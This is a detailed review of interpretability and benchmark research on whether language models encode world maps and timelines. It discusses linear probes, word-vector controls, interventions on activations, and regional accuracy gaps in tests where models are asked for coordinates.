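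Chance may be too easy a standard, though. A probe with no information about a country might put it in the middle of the map, which is usually more accurate than a random guess. If places were spread evenly over a disc, a probe that always guessed the centre would score about 0.29. The results for countries and states are much better than that, but the result for New York's boroughs is not, which fits with Garg's finding about spelling.

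For countries left out when fitting the probe, it generally predicted the right direction from the centre of the map but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They concede that a hierarchy of group memberships could produce the same result. If the activations record that a place is in the Andes or in Spanish-speaking America, a probe fitted without Peru can still estimate roughly where Peru is from its neighbours. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) takes up this objection by comparing language models with static word vectors.

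The model might also store the latitudes of cities and lakes separately, with the probe merely adding them together. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without any examples of one kind of place or work, such as lakes or songs, and tested them on the kind left out. For places around the world, the proximity error for the largest model rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so a probe fitted without lakes, for example, mostly works for lakes. Songs, films and books were the main exception, with a rise from 0.159 to 0.271. Even there, the dates stayed largely in the correct order, so the probe probably erred mainly by shifting all works of one kind earlier or later.

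They also reduced the number of weights, to leave the probe less room to memorise. They did this with principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with new ones ordered by how much the activations vary along them, so that a probe can use only the first few. With a few dozen components or fewer, the predictions were already in roughly the right order, but a high R² required many more. This pattern fits the idea that the model has internal coordinates, which the probe has to stretch and bend into latitude and longitude. It also shows that location is fairly prominent in the activations.

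### Larger models, uneven maps

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested nearly the same world places on Pythia, Llama-2 and nine other families of text-only models. They prompted each model with "Where is X in the world?" and probed the last token of the name. The probes recovered a recognisable map even from tiny models, and R² rose consistently with model size. Training data and design also mattered. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size, and two families trained on many languages did slightly worse than comparable ones.

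Larger models have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to use. To rule this out as the reason larger models score higher, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This is a weak control because the copied numbers give the probe no new information. A more convincing control would reduce all the models' activations to the same number of principal components before comparing the models.

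Accuracy improved on every continent as models grew, but not evenly. Godey and colleagues measured the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and found that larger models had higher coefficients. The coefficient compares the typical gap between two countries' errors with the average error, so it can rise even when every country's error falls. For example, if one country's error falls from 4 to 1 and another's from 8 to 4, the gap shrinks from 4 to 3, but the coefficient rises because the second country's error has gone from twice the first's to four times as large. Pythia-1B's errors were worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America.

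To find out why, they counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, Pythia's training data. They didn't count the names of the places themselves because some, like the Swiss town of Fully, are also ordinary English words. Errors were smaller for places in countries that were mentioned often, although the relationship was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population made no difference.

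The probes may have contributed to the unevenness. They were trained on the same world set, which Gurnee and Tegmark describe as skewed towards the English-speaking world, with far more railway stations in Britain than anywhere else. A probe trained on many British examples and few from Oceania would make larger errors in Oceania even if the model represented both regions equally well. Repeating the study with equal numbers of places per country would help separate the probes' contribution from the model's.

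### Flat maps, globes and circles

Longitude is awkward for a linear probe because the probe must predict very different values for some places that are close together. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are neighbours on the globe but sit at opposite edges of a flat map.

jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this by predicting three coordinates instead of two. For a globe of radius 1, a place at latitude φ and longitude θ has

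x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ, z = sin φ

and places on either side of the 180° line get similar values. The probe used activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model tuned for conversation. Measured in a straight line through the Earth, the average error was 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. The test was easier than Gurnee and Tegmark's, because jacob_drori first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places, those that the model could not assign to the right country. The post also doesn't say whether a flat map would have fitted worse.

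Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, made that comparison in three small text-only models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each candidate shape they calculated how far apart every two cities should be, then looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduced those distances. On new cities, they measured the mismatch as

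S = Σ(distance in the projection − distance on the shape)² ÷ Σ(distance on the shape)²

and reported −log S, so higher is better. A sphere did best in all three models. In Llama it scored 2.29, against 1.93 to 2.12 for a flat map, a cylinder and distances along the Earth's surface. The margins are small, and surface distances start at a disadvantage, since no arrangement of points joined by straight lines can reproduce them exactly.

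The prompts in this experiment named three people and their cities, and asked which of two lived closer to the third. The models were right 49 to 55 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Although the activations fitted a globe quite well, the models barely used that layout, if at all, to answer a question about distance.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, needed almost no training examples. They used *text embeddings*, the single list of numbers that a commercial service returns for a whole text. To make an axis for latitude, they subtracted the embedding of one place from that of another at the opposite extreme, did the same for a second pair, and added the differences. They then scored every other place by how closely its embedding pointed along that axis. With Google's text-embedding-004,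 the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with longitude at 0.94. However, the places were famous, and outsiders can't check whether images were used in the model's training. The method also placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are ordinary words.

Feuerstein and colleagues then looked for signs that longitude forms a closed circle. They divided well-known cities into three stretches, each with its own axis. For the stretch from Tokyo east to Manhattan, which crosses the 180° line, the cities' scores correlated with their correct order at 0.93. This counts against the idea that the embeddings hold longitude only as a straight line from −180 to 180, because Los Angeles would then have been placed beyond Manhattan on this axis. But three well-ordered stretches don't necessarily form a circle, and the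 correlation for the stretch from Budapest to Tokyo was only 0.70. The researchers say only that the model may represent longitude as circular.

Representations of dates vary more in shape. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve in GPT-2 small, an early text-only model. For days of the year, Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle fitted best in all three models they tested, with December next to January. The shape also changed with the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt fell into separate clusters.

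Feuerstein and colleagues found that an axis built from early and late texts put American presidents' speeches in nearly the right order and did well on daily news from 2020 to 2025. It worked for texts dated between those used to build it but failed for texts outside that range. They conclude that such an axis follows changes in what people write about rather than time in general. News about the pandemic, for example, would separate 2020 from 2023 without helping to order 2024 and 2025.

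### Changing the activations

None of these probes shows that a model uses the information the probe recovers. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use in individual *neurons*. A neuron is a unit within a layer that computes one number from the activation and adds back a fixed pattern scaled by that number. The two researchers searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some that tracked latitude, longitude or date by themselves, for all kinds of places or works. The model learned these weights from text, without coordinates as training targets, although the researchers needed the probe to find these neurons.

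They then interfered with four neurons in the smallest Llama-2 model. One of them correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a work by a named creator "was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of fixed values, and recorded which decade the model predicted. For each of the three works they tried, changing the neuron's value could change the prediction.

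The researchers tested the two space neurons only by setting each to zero and finding the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. With one neuron off, the model was much worse at predicting climate codes for tropical towns. With the other off, the probability of "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes fell to about a seventh of its original value. It makes sense that a location neuron would matter in these passages, but they come from lists of the ten worst cases, so the average effect may be tiny. Switching a neuron off also doesn't show that changing its value would make the model locate a place somewhere else.

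In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on the spatial representations of two older text-only models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This affected both next-word prediction and performance on a task that depends on geographical information, and they conclude that the models learn and use an internal model of space. The effect on performance shows that the altered activations matter, but not that they work as a map.

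Tiblias and colleagues disturbed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations with random noise, either along the directions that held the circle of dates or, as a control, along randomly chosen ones. Noise in as few as two of the date directions made the model worse at questions such as who took a bus first. Noise in random directions had no detectable effect until it covered about a hundred of them. The team did not repeat the experiment with cities.

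## Whether the decoded map is more than word association

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that a probe could produce their world map from little more than country labels. Word associations alone reveal a good deal about which country a place is in, because places in the same country share a language, a currency, institutions and neighbours. To show that a language model has its own map, researchers have to find information in its activations that is missing from word counts.

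### Early comparisons with static vectors

The obvious control is to fit the same kind of probe to static word vectors. Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues did this in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), using 440 cities with one-word names. They fitted a linear formula on 124 of the cities and tested it on the other 316. Placing cities at random gives an average error of about 10,000 km. The error was 2,604 km with a version of GloVe, a popular set of static vectors, and 1,437 km with vectors from latent semantic analysis, the method that Louwerse and Zwaan had applied to newspapers. The worst errors came mainly from names better known for something else, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor).

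Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed five text-only models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, as well as static Word2Vec vectors, for the positions of 3,527 cities. They measured how much smaller the error was with the true coordinates than with coordinates shuffled among the cities. With a linear probe, the reduction was 50 per cent for Word2Vec, 56 per cent for the large version of BERT and 36 to 47 per cent for the other four models. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec did better than all five. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 km, which is accurate enough to identify a city's continent but little more.

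This comparison was unfair because the Word2Vec vectors were trained on at least thirty times as much text as BERT. Gurnee and Tegmark instead attributed the language models' poor results to their size, since the largest had only 345 million parameters. But they did not test static vectors on their own much larger set of places, so their study left open how much of Llama-2's score static vectors could have matched.

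### The same places, with and without a language model

Elan Barenholtz ran that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. He used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, train-test split, and type of probe, but replaced the activations with GloVe vectors computed from six billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. For names of several words, he averaged the word vectors, so "Lake Victoria" became the average of "lake" and "victoria", which does not distinguish the African lake from the Australian state.

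On the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers, averaged GloVe vectors predicted latitude with an R² of 0.47 and longitude with an R² of 0.53. Llama-2-7B's activations scored 0.88 for both. The activations contain 4,096 numbers and the GloVe vectors only 300, but when Barenholtz compressed the activations to 300 components, the scores fell only to 0.86 and 0.87. So averaged word vectors capture about half the variation, and the language model's activations capture more.

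Part of the gap arises because GloVe gives places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, so London in England and London in Ontario have separate vectors. Each vector is computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such vectors. Pythia-2.8B is the smaller and less thoroughly trained of the two language models, and the median error is the distance from the true location within which half of the predictions fall.

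| Input to the probe | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
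| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. This is possible because R² adds up squared errors, so a few very large errors count as much as many moderate ones. Pythia must be placing most names fairly well and some very badly. Barenholtz's statement that static vectors match Pythia on coordinates holds only for R². Llama-2's median error of 758 km is less than a third of the article vectors'.

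To find what in the word vectors lets a probe predict longitude, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of eastern or western place names. Eastern names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western names to American universities such as Purdue and Baylor. "Dengue" was among the words most strongly associated with southern places. None of these words gives a location, but similarity to some of them correlated with position at up to 0.45. The information is also spread widely. Removing the directions spanned by country names lowered R² by only about 0.09, two to three times the drop from removing those spanned by matched random words.

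### What knowing the country is worth

An R² of 0.88 sounds like a detailed map. Take six cities in three countries, and suppose that a probe knows the average latitude of each country's cities and nothing else:

| City | True latitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø, Norway | 69.6 | 64.75 |
| Oslo, Norway | 59.9 | 64.75 |
| Kano, Nigeria | 12.0 | 9.25 |
| Lagos, Nigeria | 6.5 | 9.25 |
| Iquitos, Peru | −3.7 | −7.85 |
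| Lima, Peru | −12.0 | −7.85 |

The squared errors add up to about 97. Guessing the overall mean of 22.05 for every city gives a total of about 5,859, so R² is 1 − 97/5,859, or 0.98. But the probe gives Tromsø and Oslo the same latitude, though they are almost ten degrees apart. Predicting every city's latitude exactly would raise R² by only 0.02.

The same pattern holds in the real data. Barenholtz calculated what a probe would score if it had each place's true country and always predicted that country's average position among the training places. This "oracle" scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2. Correct country labels for every place, with no information about locations within a country, would therefore be enough to beat the model on the measure that made the decoded map famous.

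Barenholtz tested whether the probes capture location within a country by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true positions, then correlating what was left. The oracle scores 0 on this test by design. Across the 6,690 places, Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, against 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Llama-2 therefore contains some information about, for example, which Norwegian towns are further north, but the signal is weak. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose to 0.93 and 0.94, so the detail within countries was, on balance, adding error.

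Those low correlations may understate what the activations contain. A probe that minimises total squared error is likely to fit mainly the differences between countries, which make up 96 to 97 per cent of the variation. Barenholtz therefore removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear formula could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to the remainder. R² necessarily dropped to about zero, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed the structure shared with the averaged word vectors, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

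This seems to me the best evidence in the study that Llama-2 has geographical detail beyond a list of countries. Most of that detail is not available, at least linearly, in averaged word vectors. The form of this detail is still unclear. Knowing only that a town is in Lapland or Tyrol would also help to order places within Norway or Austria, and a model could link a town to its province through associations with local dialects, rivers and newspapers. The article vectors carry more of these associations, so they would be a stricter control for this test than averages over a name.

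The evidence of fine detail is weaker for dates. A century label alone predicts the year a historical figure died with an R² of 1.00, to two decimals. Within centuries, no method compared had a correlation above 0.14 with the true order. Overall, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable.

### Leaving out a continent

When Gurnee and Tegmark left single countries out of the probe's training data, the predictions still lay in roughly the right direction. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method had a negative R² for both latitude and longitude: −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors.

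In this test, a probe with no information about the region left out can be expected to score an R² below zero. If half of all places were at 90° west and half at 90° east, the overall mean would be 0, and guessing it would give errors of 90 degrees. A probe fitted only on the eastern half, with no information about the west, would guess 90° east for western places and miss by 180 degrees. With each half left out in turn, R² would be 1 − 180²/90², or −3. Scores near zero in Barenholtz's test may therefore reflect some real information. With Asia left out, half of the latitudes decoded from Llama-2 for Asian places were within 6.5 degrees of the true values, compared with 12 degrees for GloVe, although the typical error in longitude was 70 degrees.

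The two results don't conflict. A probe fitted without Peru can still use what Andean and Spanish-speaking places have in common, from Ecuador, Bolivia and Chile, to predict a rough direction, but a probe fitted without the Americas has to extend its formula to a region unlike anything it was fitted on. Gurnee and Tegmark also used a different score, which credited the right direction and the right order of closeness, whereas R² penalises any error in absolute position, even when an entire continent is shifted but its internal layout is correct.

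A model whose activations held longitude as a single straight direction should have passed the continent test. But the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts coordinates spread over many waves, which the probe has to combine into a straight line. Weights that straighten the waves over Eurasia and Africa may not do so over the Americas. Failure on a missing continent is therefore evidence against simple, global coordinates, but the model could still have a map in a more awkward form. If static vectors also put missing countries in the right direction, the country test would be much weaker evidence that the map is more than word association, but Barenholtz did not repeat that test.

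The methods differed more clearly when Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five blocks by year of death and left out one block at a time. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11. GloVe scored −0.11, and the article vectors, which had scored about as well as Llama-2 on familiar periods, scored −0.27. In this test, the language models provided a little information about chronological order within the omitted blocks that fixed word associations did not.

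### How fair the control is

The article vectors have an advantage over Llama-2 because someone has already determined which place each one stands for (which London, for example), while Llama-2 must infer this from the letters of the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the test places. Barenholtz concedes both points and presents the vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once a place has been identified. This supports his main conclusion that a high R² does not distinguish a representation of the world from word association. He does not claim that language models lack internal maps, and the largest model he tested has a tenth as many parameters as the largest Llama-2.

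A second reply, which I find more interesting, is that a compressed table of associations can itself have the shape of a map. "Word association" and "map" are then not competing explanations, although the control is designed as if they were. Finding the same layout in GloVe shows that the layout is easy to learn, but it doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks it.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models store location as a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a mixture of the nearest points, and that larger models add more points and finer scales. This structure would largely remove the opposition between a map and word association, because a coarse mesh would be hard to distinguish from a list of countries and a fine one would work as a map. They propose examining saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see whether separate labels for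 places gradually form a coherent geometry.

### Whether models use the coordinates

To find out whether a model relies on the coordinates that a probe finds, Chen and colleagues ran a probe in reverse. They calculated how each number in a city's activation affected the probe's error, then nudged the activation to reduce that error:

new activation = old activation − gradient of the probe's error

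After up to 80 such steps, the probe places the city closer to its true position. Adding the gradient instead makes the probe place it farther away. Chen and colleagues altered the activation halfway through GPT-Neo, at the last token of the city's name, and had the model complete the sentence "<city> is located in the country of".

Nudging cities towards their true positions raised the share of correct answers by 0.0018, or about one answer in 550. Pushing them away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates helped little. The drop doesn't necessarily show that the model uses latitude. Eighty unconstrained steps in the wrong direction may produce activations that no real text would cause, and a model can fail on those either way.

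A more telling experiment altered Tokyo's activation so that the probe placed it in Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer. These scores came from a separate classifier that the researchers had trained on GPT-Neo's last layer, not from the model's own next-word predictions. The result could also come from a list of country labels rather than a map. If the direction that the probe decodes as "far to the south-west" is a sum of those labels, moving Tokyo's activation along it will still strengthen "Argentina".

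Later work on numerical properties offers weaker support for geography than for other subjects. Heinzerling and Inui, in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), found that a few directions in the activations of Llama-2-13B predict the number the model will state when asked about a property. Predicting the model's own answers, right or wrong, comes closer to showing that the model uses these directions than predicting the true values does. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) altered such directions while text-only models compared two people or places. The directions recovered every property well, with R² above 0.8. For two properties, altering them had a much larger effect than adding a random vector. The difference was smaller for latitude, and the researchers suggest that the direction may not matter there. So latitude may be easy to decode but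 have little effect on the model's answers, at least in this task.

Intervention has gone further for objects in an imagined scene. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers changed activations along directions such as "right" or "above" and checked whether the model's answer about the objects' arrangement changed to match. It did in 74 per cent of 600 cases. Out of 100 cases per direction, the intervention succeeded in all 100 for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". If the model used the "in front"/"behind" axis for depth, one would expect the intervention to work in both directions.

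One way to avoid unnatural activations is the *interchange intervention*, which *RAVEL* (2024) adopts as a standard for testing explanations of how models work. The researcher copies in a value that the model computed for a different text, rather than pushing an activation in some direction. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) gives a simple example. If the researcher has found where the model keeps a city's country, copying Tokyo's value into a sentence about Toronto should make the model output that Toronto is in Japan, but should not change its answer about Toronto's continent. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, also requires that changing one attribute alter the answer only when the question is about that attribute.

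This test works well for separate facts, but passing it would be evidence against a map. Moving a city on a map from Canada to Japan also changes its continent. If researchers could change the country without changing the continent, they would have evidence that the model stores the two as separate entries.

A test for a map should instead move a place within its country, so that labels such as "Norway" cannot explain the result. Suppose researchers alter the activation for Tromsø so that a probe reads Oslo's latitude. If the model uses latitude, it should no longer answer that Tromsø has midnight sun in June, but it should still answer that people there speak Norwegian and pay in kroner. If the alteration moves Tromsø only to 68° north, which is still inside the Arctic Circle, the midnight sun answer should stay the same. A random change of the same size should not change any of these answers.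 None of the experiments above moved a place in this way. The model also has to answer the unaltered question correctly, which rules out models that only guess, like the small ones that Tiblias and colleagues asked about distances.

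## Asking models where places are: accuracy and regional bias

Researchers can ask a model where places are even without access to its activations. The pattern of errors can suggest how the model stores places, though wrong answers don't prove that it has no internal map. Users also receive these answers, so errors mainly about places in some regions matter whether or not the model has such a map.

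### A map drawn from single answers

In August 2025 a blogger drew maps of the world from the answers to one question. Each prompt gave a latitude and a longitude and told the model to reply "Land" or "Water". The blogger then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words:

share of land = P("Land") ÷ [P("Land") + P("Water")]

If "Land" has a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, land's share of the two is 0.75, and the point is shaded three-quarters of the way from water to land. Covering the globe at every second degree of latitude and longitude takes 16,200 questions. The model answers each one separately, so it never processes the resulting map. For models whose companies don't release probabilities, the blogger asked each question a few times and used the share of "Land" replies.

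The maps from Alibaba's text-only Qwen2.5 models improved with model size. The map from the 500-million-parameter model showed the whole Earth as land, and the one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed vaguely more land in the north-east than in the south-west. At 7 billion parameters, large smooth patches roughly matched the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and the next size up added shapes like Africa and South America. The map from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was mostly right but showed Australia as far too big. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, also text-only, produced one of the sharpest maps of all.

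Size was not the only influence on the quality of the maps. A Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had trained further on code drew a much worse map than the ordinary version of the same size. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters and takes images as well as text, drew a worse map than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The test also included the large text-only models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and Grok models all process images, so their maps are weaker evidence of what models learn from text alone. The blogger compared the maps by eye and gave no scores.

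The small models' errors are the most informative. These models drew smooth blobs the size of continents, whereas a model that had only memorised points should produce specks of land around big cities, because web text gives coordinates mostly for towns. The blogger inferred that the small models have some internal sense of geographical distance. The blobs count against simple lookup, but a model could also produce them by filling in between memorised points, since a point between two known land points is probably land. The smallest blobs may need only a rule that northern and eastern coordinates tend to mean land. One map also had a cross, unrelated to the Earth's geography, along the points where latitude and longitude were the same number.

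One reader thought it was too romantic to describe a "blind" model as discovering the Earth, because its training text probably included public databases of coordinates. Another argued that the maps understate what the models know, since many people could sketch the continents from memory but would struggle to say what lies at 14° south, 38° east. A third had asked GPT-4 to draw countries by writing code and got more detail than the coordinate questions had revealed.

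Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested for memorisation more directly in *GPSBench*. They asked 14 models to name a city from its coordinates, then shifted the coordinates at random by amounts ranging from the typical error of a good GPS reading to that of a rough internet location. Accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that the models rely on general geographical knowledge rather than memorised strings. But the largest typical shift was only a kilometre, or about 0.01 degrees of latitude, so a model that had memorised coordinates rounded to one decimal place would also pass.

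In their second, stronger test, the models had to give a city's longitude from its name and exact latitude. One question was about a San Diego at 10.33° north, far south of the Californian city. If the models had memorised a gazetteer, they could have recalled the answers, but on average they came within a tenth of a degree only 8.3 per cent of the time.

### Errors in kilometres

*Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser, 2023) was the first study to ask large text-only models for coordinates in plain language, and it was small by later standards. It tested Meta's OPT and the first LLaMA on the 3,527 cities that Liétard and colleagues had used with probes. The models completed sentences such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are", either with no examples or after seeing three completed sentences about other cities.

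| Model (13 billion parameters) | Examples in the prompt | Cities answered | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | none | 18% | 2,452 km |
| OPT | three | 98% | 6,830 km |
| LLaMA | none | 89% | 864 km |
| LLaMA | three | 99% | 1,069 km |
| LLaMA, asked for "latitude and longitude" | none | 31% | 386 km |

The best figure, 386 km, covers less than a third of the cities, because for the rest the model wrote something other than coordinates, such as the city's country. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that models without examples give coordinates mainly for cities whose coordinates appeared in their training text, whereas examples lead them to guess. They report an 85 per cent improvement over the static word vectors of the earlier study, but those vectors had to place every city. Calculated from the row where LLaMA answered almost every time, the improvement is about 59 per cent. OPT and LLaMA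 also differ in accuracy at the same size, so the number of parameters alone does not determine accuracy.

To check whether LLaMA responds to the meaning of "near", the same team had it complete "Albany, New York is near" and "Albany, New York and", as well as the same phrases for 92 other American cities. LLaMA tended to name closer cities more often after "near" (a correlation of −0.33 between distance and frequency). After "and", the correlation was only −0.12. The answers to both prompts were about equally related to how often two cities appeared together in a large web corpus, so co-occurrence alone does not explain the difference. When the prompt left out the state, the cities that LLaMA placed near Albany clustered in two regions, one in New York and one around Albany, California.

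LLaMA's estimates of distances were better still, with a correlation of 0.92 with the true distances. The team turned them into a map by multidimensional scaling and used it to locate each city from the others, with an average error of 347 km. The same method had an error of 190 km with true distances, presumably because it flattens a curved surface, and 1,440 km with random distances. Co-occurrence counts were little better than random, with an error of 1,237 km. They are a weak baseline, however, because they were not corrected for how common each city's name is. Recchia and Louwerse had obtained good maps from word statistics with more careful methods.

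Roberts, Das and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT4GEO* that GPT-4's accuracy depended on how prominent a place was. Its figures for the heights of the 300 tallest mountains were off by 0.07 per cent on average, and those for countries' areas by about 3 per cent. It located less populous settlements less accurately, with errors of up to 4,000 km. When the researchers gave it coordinates and asked for the settlement, most of its answers were wrong. Its outlines of countries and lakes were in roughly the right area but often had the wrong shape. GPT-4 may have learned some of this from images.

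More recent models still do poorly at naming a place from its coordinates. In tests by Truong and colleagues, models named the right country in 59 to 97 per cent of their answers, the right province or state in 26 to 73 per cent, and the right city in 1 to 23 per cent. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, had the lowest city score, 1 per cent, yet it named the right country 59 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, also takes images. Wrong answers were often a famous city in the right country. The scoring was strict, because answers had to match a single reference point for each city, and a neighbouring suburb was marked wrong.

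Accuracy also varies with the kind of place. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Gemini models, which are not text-only, were off by a few hundred metres when giving the coordinates of one landmark in Innsbruck. For the more complicated locations in *Coordinates from Context* (2025), Qwen 72B's average error was 326 km. When it was asked for a rectangle enclosing each place, the overlap with the true rectangle scored 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model may therefore locate a region roughly but estimate its extent poorly.

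Some errors seem to come from inferring a place's location from the larger region that contains it. Models tended to say that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, presumably because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is almost two degrees further north. When Truong and colleagues added the cities' coordinates to such questions, accuracy rose from 70 to 100 per cent. The models could compare two latitudes but did not retrieve them without help. The whole set had only 22 questions, so the percentages are rough.

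### Which countries models get wrong

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 national statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. With about 200 countries for each statistic, this came to 2,225 questions per model. Fifteen of the models were open ones such as Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen, which process only text. The researchers scored each answer by

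error = |answer − true value| ÷ the larger of the two

so that 0 is exact and 1 is the worst possible. An answer of 4 million for a country of 5 million people has an error of 0.2.

| Countries | Mean error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

All 20 models were more accurate for some regions than others, and three-quarters of them had their largest error in Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all rich, and 13 of them were European. The 15 with the largest errors were all poor, and their errors were nearly three times as large.

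Part of this gap may come from how error is measured. Suppose a model overstates emissions by 0.1 tonnes per person in two countries, one that emits 8 tonnes per person and one that emits 0.1. The relative error is about 0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Emissions per person were among the statistics with the largest gaps. Some values are also easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly all rich countries have full access to electricity, so a model can answer "100 per cent" without knowing anything specific about the country. A fairer comparison would measure how much better a model does than a guess based only on the country's income group.

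Accuracy differs by region in most later tests, but the ranking of regions varies between tests. On the tasks in *GPSBench* that need knowledge of real places, the average score was 75.8 per cent for North America and 74.6 for Oceania, but 61.8 for the Middle East and 59.6 for East Asia. For naming the city at given coordinates, the average was 14.7 per cent in North America, 11.0 in Western Europe, 3.8 in East Asia and 2.6 in South Asia. Density probably explains some of the gap in naming cities, since a densely settled area has more towns that a model could name by mistake. Scores differed much less by region for calculating with coordinates, which needs no knowledge of places.

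*ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts from Wikipedia. Models did best on South America, followed by North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia. This order held across model families and sizes, but 78 per cent of the questions were about North America, so the scores for the other continents are based on far fewer questions. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that all the models it covers judged statements from the Global North more accurately than statements from the Global South.

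Distances are an exception. Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate the distance between pairs of cities on the same continent and found no consistent difference between continents. For cities of more than half a million people, the average error was 13 per cent in North America, 14 in Europe, 18 in Africa and Asia, and 20 in South America. For towns of fewer than 20,000, it was 51 per cent in North America and 33 in Africa. Each average covers only 40 pairs and depends heavily on which towns are drawn, but the results show that models can also be badly wrong about obscure places in rich countries.

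### When there is no right answer

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) asked models to rate places on measures with a true value, such as infant mortality, and on traits without one, such as how intelligent a town's residents are, where a researcher has to look for a pattern across places. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and surroundings, and asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9. The world maps used 2,000 locations. Of the five models tested, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B are text-only, Google trained Gemini Pro on images too, and OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were trained on.

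For facts, the measure of accuracy was Spearman's ρ, which compares the order of the models' ratings with the true order and is 1 when the two are identical. All five models did fairly well on infant mortality, scoring from 0.68 for Llama 2 to 0.83 for GPT-4 Turbo. The models also shared errors, such as ranking the population density of places in Africa and India too low.

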